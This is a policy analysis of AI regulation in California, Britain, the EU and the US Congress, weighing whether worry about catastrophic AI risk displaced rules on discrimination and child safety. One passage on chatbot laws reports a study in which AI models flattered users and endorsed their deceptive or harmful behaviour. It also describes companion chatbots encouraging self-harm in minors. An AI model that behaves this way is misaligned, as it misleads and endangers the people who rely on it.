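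In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan called the pause a commitment to getting the legislation right and "not a retreat". Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) blamed the industry. Bauer-Kahan had chosen the pause, but because she sits in the Assembly, a senator had to make the request for her. According to the bill's history at FastDemocracy, the request that sent it to the inactive file came from Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Since he was acting for Bauer-Kahan, his request does not show that he was trying to block a rival bill.

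Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about employers who let software make decisions without oversight, but that the bill would impose notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to "overly broad restrictions" on how employers could use the technology, HR Dive reported. He didn't say that the state should worry about frontier models first. In the same season he signed SB 53, a frontier-safety law that mostly requires transparency.

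### The 2026 bills

McNerney came back with a smaller bill. SB 7 had covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and firing. SB 947 concentrated on discipline, firing and "deactivation", according to California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). (Deactivation is how app companies cut off a driver or courier.)

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on one, a human has to corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker afterwards and describe the data on request. The bill also forbids employers to use software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. No other state had a ban on relying solely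 on software for these decisions. Sen. McNerney's office announced that both houses passed the bill with more votes than it needed.

Legislators also narrowed AB 1018, but it didn't become law. Over two years, amendments removed a right to opt out of automated decisions, then the duty to submit systems to outside audits, and finally the impact assessments, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1018*. The remaining text mostly required developers to provide instructions and gave people a right to learn about and appeal decisions that went against them.

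Businesses still opposed it. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called the August amendments "meaningful improvements" but objected that companies would still face lawsuits and another set of state rules. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association among the opponents and records that the bill died after failing to pass the Senate by the deadline, even after an amendment for organisations covered by federal health-privacy law.

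On 30 September, the last day to act on bills, Newsom signed several AI bills that unions wanted. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine bills on their list. Newsom vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) counts SB 947 and AB 1883, a bill on workplace surveillance, among the session's victories for digital rights.

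### Would the bias bills have passed without SB 1047?

The best evidence against displacement is that a broad bill on automated decisions failed four years in a row, whatever was happening to frontier-safety bills. Bauer-Kahan's first attempt failed in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) attributed that failure to broad industry opposition. Bauer-Kahan's second attempt failed in 2024, the year of SB 1047, her third in 2025, the year of the milder SB 53, and her fourth in 2026, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Four failures are a small sample, and a bill can fail for different reasons in different years. Still, anyone who blames SB 1047 for the 2024 defeat has to explain why the bill also failed in years without it.

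SB 1047 and AB 2930 were in different chambers for most of August 2024, so they didn't compete for the same committee's time. SB 1047 had passed the Senate in May and needed approval from the Assembly Appropriations Committee and then the full Assembly. AB 2930 had passed the Assembly and was in the Senate. The bills overlapped on a chamber's floor only when SB 1047 returned to the Senate for final approval on 29 August, the day after senators had voted to keep AB 2930 under consideration. They could have competed earlier in the session, or for the attention of reporters and outside advocates, but those are less direct ways to defeat a bill.

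Cost to the state may explain the cuts to AB 2930, but it doesn't explain the later defeats well. California's appropriations committees put expensive bills on a "suspense file" and later decide many of them in a single sitting, usually with little public explanation, so it's hard to tell whether a budget concern is real or an excuse. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved AB 1018 in August 2025, but the bill still stalled. SB 947 became law, although it too had a cost to the state, according to the Senate labor committee's analysis.

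Business opposition explains more. AB 2930 would have affected any company that used software to make important decisions about people, so it drew objections from the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating-app company Bumble and the drug company Pfizer, as well as the tech industry. More than 150 organisations and individuals also opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one. But SB 1047 would have directly regulated only a handful of developers, and legislators may find it easier to defy them than to defy employers and hospitals across the state.

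In 2024 Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. His bill passed every vote unanimously until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which lowered the fines and made them harder to impose. Pluribus News reported that the changes closely followed Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal withdrew the bill, as Bauer-Kahan did hers, and said that opponents had deliberately targeted the Senate's appropriations process. Opposition of that kind can explain the bill's failure without any reference to extinction warnings, and it fits AB 2930 well too.

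It doesn't fit every failure. AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content, had support from Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. It died in the same week because, its author complained, the Senate didn't take it up. So a shortage of time, or of interest, can finish off an AI bill even with large companies behind it. This is the sort of death that a displacement theory would predict, although no account of it mentions SB 1047. (AB 3211 was also about labelling, so its death wouldn't show that frontier safety had displaced a bill on discrimination.)

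Newsom's preferences explain much of the rest. In *California Legislative Session Roundup*, Williams (2024) counts three major tech bills that Newsom vetoed that year, including SB 1047. He vetoed SB 7 the next year, and Bauer-Kahan delayed AB 1018 partly to negotiate with his office. He objected that SB 1047 wasn't focused enough on risky uses. SB 7 was about one risky use, but he objected that it covered too many harmless tools. A governor could sincerely hold both views, but both vetoes left companies with more freedom.

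A comprehensive AI bill also failed in Connecticut, which had no bill as prominent as SB 1047. Governor Ned Lamont effectively killed it in 2024 by threatening a veto. Colorado's governor reluctantly signed a comprehensive AI bill that year. Bauer-Kahan's earlier efforts had helped inspire the Colorado law, so her idea could pass where the politics were more favorable.

The best case for displacement comes from autumn 2025, when Newsom signed the frontier-safety law SB 53, vetoed SB 7 and never received AB 1018. A critic could reasonably suspect that he would accept only so much AI regulation, and that SB 53 had brought him to that limit. If so, he should have been less willing to sign labor protections whenever he signed rules for frontier models.

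But in 2026 Newsom signed both kinds of bill. Bauer-Kahan and McNerney each passed a bill that year to help set up outside reviews of AI, with a registry of auditors and a process for approving the organisations that assess the largest models, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), from Sen. McNerney's office. Tobey and colleagues noted that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. He signed SB 947 two weeks later. The biggest change since 2025 was the pressure on him. Unions had told him that their support for a presidential run would depend on his record on AI. SB 947 was also narrower than the bill he had rejected.

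Critics can still point to the 2026 session, when Bauer-Kahan's registry for auditors passed in the same month that AB 1018 lost its impact assessments and then died. This seems to support the complaint that lawmakers would rather examine frontier models than software that rejects tenants. However, the reviews of AI models are voluntary, while AB 1018 would have created legal duties and exposed companies to lawsuits. A preference for rules that cost businesses less explains the contrast at least as well as a preference for addressing future risks.

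### Did anyone involved blame SB 1047?

No legislator, sponsor or lobbyist appears to have said publicly that SB 1047 used up the time or political capital that AB 2930 needed. Alex Hanna of DAIR came closest, telling CalMatters that SB 1047 showed lawmakers were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. Hanna said the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

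Hanna was right about the noise, but she was judging the legislature's priorities from outside, and she didn't say that SB 1047 had stopped work on another bill. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine who studies technology and marginalised workers, explained the failure of AB 2930 differently, calling it a disappointing reflection of "the power of tech capital" in the state's politics.

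Even if SB 1047 took up none of the legislature's time, it might have hurt AB 2930, the discrimination bill, by bringing new lobbyists to Sacramento who could then work against both. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in the spring of 2024 and opposed both bills. But SB 1047 could equally have helped AB 2930 by drawing opposition away from it. None of the six AI bills that went to the Senate Appropriations Committee that August had provoked as much backlash as SB 1047, and a company busy writing open letters about that bill may have put less effort into fighting AB 2930. Lobbying records might help settle this if they showed how companies split their effort between the bills, but the companies' own staff would know better.

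Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's representative in San Francisco, advised California lawmakers on SB 1047, AB 2930 and the labelling bill together. He said the three bills would accomplish most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do.

Bauer-Kahan had the most reason to resent SB 1047, but she voted for it on 28 August 2024, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate committee had gutted her own bill thirteen days before the vote, and she gave that bill up three days after it.

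## Did the dispute change what British and European rules cover?

California's legislators dealt with catastrophic risk and discrimination in separate bills. In Britain and the European Union, officials had to cover both in the same documents: the agenda of a summit, the remit of a research institute and a code of practice for AI companies. Readers can compare versions of these documents to see whether discrimination was dropped, though the reason may be less clear.

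### The Bletchley summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the main British and American union federations, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to him. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) quotes much of the letter. The signatories objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules, but did not mention a dated forecast. They cited people fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They wanted affected workers and communities to have an equal say, and argued that dealing with present harms would prepare governments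 for future ones.

The organisers of the UK's AI Safety Summit deliberately chose a narrow agenda. The government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control as the main concerns. It described bias, misinformation and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reports that officials justified the summit's scope by pointing to these other forums.

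Leaving some issues to other processes is a sensible way to plan a two-day summit for about 100 people, provided those processes work. For Britain, the introduction cited a white paper under which existing regulators would apply a set of principles that had no legal force. This gave no new rights to a worker fired by software, but the summit also imposed no legal duties on the developers of frontier models.

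The UK government's programme did include bias, which shared one of four roundtables on risk with election disruption, crime and global inequality. The others were about misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and only the last was directly about existential risk. One organiser later told a House of Commons committee that some people called the subjects of the first roundtable short-term risks, but that "we should think of all these things as short term". According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said that existential risk was nothing to be "losing sleep over right now" but would have very serious consequences if it materialised. Price made much the same case for taking unlikely disasters seriously.

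Critics had some access to the summit. Amba Kak of AI Now, which had signed the letter, attended both days. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned ministers and company executives that a handful of firms were gaining too much power over the economy. The UK government's summary recorded a "substantive discussion" of AI's wider effects on society, though it described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing".

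In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the term "frontier model" "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". That was true of the definition four AI companies had adopted, which covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and so, read literally, would never apply to anything already on sale. But the British government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, so it included the leading existing models, though not simpler software.

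Vice President Kamala Harris gave the critics' case its most prominent hearing that week in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI-designed bioweapons and large cyberattacks could endanger humanity and "demand global action" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned after a biased face-recognition match.

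Harris used the word "existential" loosely, since losing a health plan is a different kind of disaster from human extinction, but her argument doesn't depend on the word. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", and in the same speech she announced an American AI Safety Institute and a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

Critics can fairly argue that governments at the Bletchley summit spent time on catastrophic risk that they could have spent discussing present harms. But the summit isn't evidence that anyone lost legal protection as a result.

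### The House of Lords and its three-year forecast

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came close to adopting the distraction argument in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

Witnesses disagreed about whether the British government had been distracted. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought AI safety was important but said the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks", while its plans for skills and for disrupted industries were slipping. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, replied that the rhetoric had changed but the work was still balanced. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute,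 thought national security had to come first.

The committee found some support for McLean's view, including a £400,000 government competition on fairness in AI. The AI Safety Institute had £100 million for its first two financial years. Comparing the two exaggerates the imbalance, because the competition was only one of several programmes, but it does suggest that ministers were more enthusiastic about safety. Ministers had also disbanded two advisory bodies in 2023, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said this was needed for agility. The data-ethics board closed in the same months that a safety taskforce was growing, as one would expect if safety was displacing ethics, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

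The committee looked three years ahead, to early 2027. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage, and judged that one was unlikely in that time but nobody could rule it out. The committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten.

These forecasts also include dates. The committee used them much as other people use predictions of AGI, to decide what the government should do first. Its evidence for the ten-year forecast was mixed. Some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Stuart Russell told the committee that language models couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he wouldn't say for certain that fixing this would take researchers more than 20 years. AI agents have since become much better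 at long tasks, so this limitation is less reassuring than it was in 2024. McLean also admitted that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe, so the committee asked for some as an immediate priority.

The committee's advice would have appealed less to civil-rights groups than its warning about distraction suggests. It wanted the government to "rebalance" mainly towards opportunity, with more computing power, better skills and more support for university spin-outs. It cited a lawyer at Clifford Chance and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate dangers. The immediate dangers it stressed most were cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation.

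It did take discrimination seriously, asking the AI Safety Institute to develop "robust techniques to identify and mitigate societal risks" and urging the government to include ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers. It opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models but recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest ones.

The same Clifford Chance lawyer, Arnav Joshi, pointed to a more direct threat to people's rights in a data-protection bill then before Parliament, which would have weakened, among other things, their ability to contest decisions made by AI. That bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, also loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions, to the disadvantage of people judged by software. Ministers promoted the act as a way to help the economy grow,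 a reason unrelated to AGI.

### The institute that dropped bias

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on the last day of the summit. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for testing: how much AI could help malicious users, its effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The area on society included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".

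The institute did some of this work. It hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead research on societal impacts, according to an AI Safety Institute progress report. One of its first published case studies dealt with bias, according to a summary in We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* describes a grants programme that was meant to broaden the institute's remit to AI's effects on society as a whole. So for a while, worry about advanced AI gave Britain an additional public body that studied bias, rather than displacing such work.

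On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus.

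These assurances are hard to reconcile with the founding paper. If the work didn't change, little of it can have concerned bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address the harms it had committed to tackling.

When Kyle announced the change, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he warned that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic". But he gave no date for AGI, and he began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He also spent much of the speech on harms that were "happening right now", such as a fraud in which criminals used live deepfakes on a video call to steal $25 million. The institute was to set up a new team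 on criminal misuse, including child sexual abuse images.

Kyle kept the institute's work on crime and national security, which covered both present and future harms, and dropped discrimination, so he wasn't choosing future harms over present ones. A fear of AGI would explain why the institute still studied loss of control, but not why it took on fraud and gave up bias.

Other political motives explain the choice better. The government tied the new name to economic growth and announced it alongside an agreement with Anthropic. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described it as a turn towards defence and national security. Ministers may also have paired bias with freedom of speech to stay out of a political fight over censorship that mattered a great deal to the new Trump administration. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States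 had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. Neither Kyle's speech nor the announcement mentions American pressure, so this motive remains a guess.

Critics can still point out that the institute then backed the Alignment Project, an international research fund for making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Loi and colleagues cite the fund as an example of how the idea that AGI is inevitable influences where resources go, but they don't show that any of its money would otherwise have gone to research on bias.

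The AI Security Institute's renaming removed bias from its official remit but didn't repeal any protection. The institute was never a regulator, and the Equality Act 2010 still applies to an employer that discriminates by using software. Victims of discrimination lost a well-funded body that might have produced evidence for them. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which doesn't mention bias but doesn't rule it out.

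### Europe's code of practice

The EU's rules are easier to check for the dispute's influence, because drafters revised one list of risks in public. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both sides' concerns. It treats software for hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions as high-risk and sets rules for it. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of those risks includes harm to fundamental rights, but only where the risk is specific to the models' most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

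A voluntary code of practice sets out how these developers can comply. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs.

| Version | Where the drafters put discrimination | What it meant for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| First two drafts, November and December 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks, if large-scale | They would have to assess it |
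| Third draft, March 2025 | On a second list, of risks for possible consideration | They could leave it out |
| Final text, July 2025 | Under fundamental rights, one of five broad types of risk | They must consider it, but need a full assessment only if they find a systemic risk |

The final text requires every signatory, whatever its own views, to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

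The third draft of the code was the most controversial. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to protest that the code was making legal requirements optional. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also objected to the draft's treatment of fundamental rights.

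In the final text, the drafters gave them part of what they wanted. A signatory must now look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the code lists non-discrimination as an example of what to consider. But the code also applies the Act's test of whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Discrimination may well fail that test, because a simple model can reject women's job applications as unfairly as an advanced one. A developer can therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and stop there, which it can't do with biological weapons.

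The code's drafting history is the best evidence in the British and European documents that concern about future risks displaced present harms. Discrimination began on the same list as loss of control but ended with a weaker duty, while loss of control stayed on the list. The earlier drafts also show what the alternative would have looked like, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. But they were only proposals, and the code can't change the Act, which still counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk.

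AGI forecasts are harder to blame for the change. Three of the four compulsory risks could come from people misusing a model well short of AGI, and manipulation is arguably a present harm. The legal definition gave the drafters a reason to treat discrimination differently, and companies had their own reasons to want a shorter list. The code does use forecasts, though. Developers are asked to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have built so far. Regulators can use these estimates to know when to expect greater risk, and making them doesn't reduce anyone's protection against bias.

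OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, whether or not a developer signed, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later.

Postponing the rules for high-risk systems would harm someone turned down by hiring software more than any change the drafters made to the code. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit. It argued that companies couldn't comply properly until technical standards were ready, and presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for business.

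## Why did child safety and transparency attract both camps?

In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed two AI laws two weeks apart. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. SB 243 requires companies to take precautions when people confide in their chatbots. People could support either law without changing their minds about whether AI might cause human extinction.

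Both laws bind the companies that build AI models or offer them to the public, while a law against biased hiring software mostly binds the employers who use it. The four researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023 blamed AI's harms on "people and corporations", so laws that bind corporations fit their argument. People who fear a runaway model have a different reason to want developers bound, since only the developer can retrain the model.

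The laws also produce information or liability, which both camps can use. A civil-rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher can learn from the same published test results if the tests cover what each wants to know. Liability is useful even when nobody agrees on the right precaution, because a company that may have to pay for an injury has a reason to look for ways to prevent it.

Finally, the duties begin when a company releases a model, a child mentions suicide, or somebody gets hurt. These events are observable, so a legislator who expects AGI in 2028 and one who thinks AGI is a fantasy can both vote for such rules. SB 53 has to keep up with models that improve every year, but it can do this without a forecast because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

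### The parents' testimony

In September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Josh Hawley heard from parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after developing a romantic relationship with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. She testified that the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain trust" and to keep children engaged, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died that year at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

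The parents described deaths that had already happened, so senators didn't need to weigh probabilities. But the testimony also bore on a long-standing worry among AI safety researchers about whether developers can control what their training produces. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later chatbot bill, explains how flattery gets into a model. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In a study by Stanford computer scientists that the committee cites, AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. Users also came to trust the flattering systems more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the flaw.

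A child-safety advocate can see this as exploitation for profit. A safety researcher may see it as a small case of a larger problem, in which a system learns to win approval instead of learning to help, but could still ask for the same audit as the advocate.

Garcia also sued Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida rejected the company's defence that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output and let the case go ahead as a claim about a defective product. The parties later settled, so there was no final ruling in the case on whether chatbot makers are liable for such deaths.

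### California's chatbot laws

SB 243, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They can't offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

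The law adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors, including reminding them to take a break at least every three hours and taking reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report every year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

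Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have gone further than SB 243, which requires companies to take precautions while children use their products. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit conversations with them, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). A company would have had to keep such a chatbot away from children until it could prevent that behaviour. Nearly 70 organisations supported the bill, according to *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored it.

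Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Bauer-Kahan replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted chatbots' "most harmful characteristics" and would still have allowed educational tools. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, blamed the tech lobby, while TechNet, an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked the governor.

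Early in 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had been on opposite sides of that veto, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety advocates and civil-society groups criticised the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature, and the partners dropped the measure. State senator Steve Padilla, the Democrat who had written SB 243, then built on its framework in SB 1119. Bauer-Kahan helped write the bill, which passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to Padilla's office.

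Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Independent auditors must check whether operators comply and send their findings to the state attorney general. Families can sue over some violations, including failures to refer a child to crisis services or to notify parents. *SB 1119* (California Legislature, 2026) also deletes some of SB 243's requirements. TechNet had complained that the two sets of rules would overlap.

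At least one group that works on catastrophic risk supported SB 1119. Encode, an advocacy group that had also sponsored SB 53, backed it in committee and urged legislators to strengthen it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the pause letter, did the same, and wanted to ban designs that simulate intimacy, emotional need or human-like sentience with children.

### The federal bills

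In October 2025, a month after the parents' hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would commit a crime if they knowingly or recklessly gave minors chatbots that simulate sexual conduct or encourage suicide. They would also have to verify the age of every chatbot user, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026).

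The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal credited the parents' hearing but warned that the bill was "not across the finish line", according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), S. 4855, on 23 June 2026. It would set up a system of oversight rather than ban companions. A company would have to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, before any major update and every year after that. It would also have to publish a child-safety policy, accept incident reports from outsiders and pay for an annual independent audit. It couldn't retaliate against employees who reported dangers to children. The Federal Trade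 Commission would enforce the law, with penalties of $1,000 per violation per user, or $10,000 for some wilful violations. State laws at least as protective would stay in force.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there that August, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 4855 (119th)* (2026). On 5 August the committee advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, some covering chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

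Child safety also attracted legislators who oppose most AI regulation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had tried to stop states from regulating AI, but he joined Curtis, Schiff and the Democrat Brian Schatz in sponsoring the CHATBOT Act. In the committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, he presented the bill as a way to "put parents back in control".

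There is less evidence that AI safety organisations helped with the federal bills. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names no outside supporters of the SAFE KIDS Act, and Blumenthal thanked parents rather than advocacy groups. The clearest connection is that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have also proposed federal testing of advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

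### What SB 53 gives each side

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned the report's ideas into SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and several groups worried about AI going rogue supported it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

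In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the computer scientist Stuart Russell backed the bill because AI "could potentially cause catastrophes in the near future", which is a forecast of sorts but has no date. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media praised the same bill as a "triumph for transparency and trust" and didn't mention catastrophes.

SB 53 applies to developers who have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, about five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

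The large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft. All of this concerns catastrophic risk, and a framework could be excellent without mentioning bias, so it gives little direct help to people worried about present harms. Critics of the industry benefit mainly from the precedent that a company can face a penalty for breaking its own published promises.

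The report for each new model is more useful to them, and every frontier developer must publish one. It must list the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and the languages it supports, and give people a way to contact the company. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to interview claimants in a language the report doesn't list. A lawyer for a claimant who lost benefits could use the report to show that the agency had gone beyond what the developer supported.

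SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too, though the office doesn't have to review them. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Researchers could learn from the summary that incidents were becoming more common, but an injured person couldn't use the public-records law to get the report about their own case.

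The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The rules also help with present harms, because a developer can't use a contract to stop them from making disclosures that California's general whistleblower law protects. For example, an engineer on a safety team who discovered unlawful discrimination could report it, whatever their contract said.

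SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and only when a company fails to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework. Lofgren had objected to SB 1047 partly because it would have made companies liable under standards that didn't exist yet. SB 53 mostly avoids that problem, but it gives injured people less than SB 243 does.

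SB 53 gives unions a small role in planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster. They get three of the 14 seats on the planning group, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups get another three. The group can start only once the legislature funds it.

New York has since enacted its own frontier transparency law, the RAISE Act.

### A biased hiring tool and a teenager's death

Suppose a vendor's hiring software runs on a large developer's frontier model and wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants. If it ran on a small model, SB 53 wouldn't apply at all.

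Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
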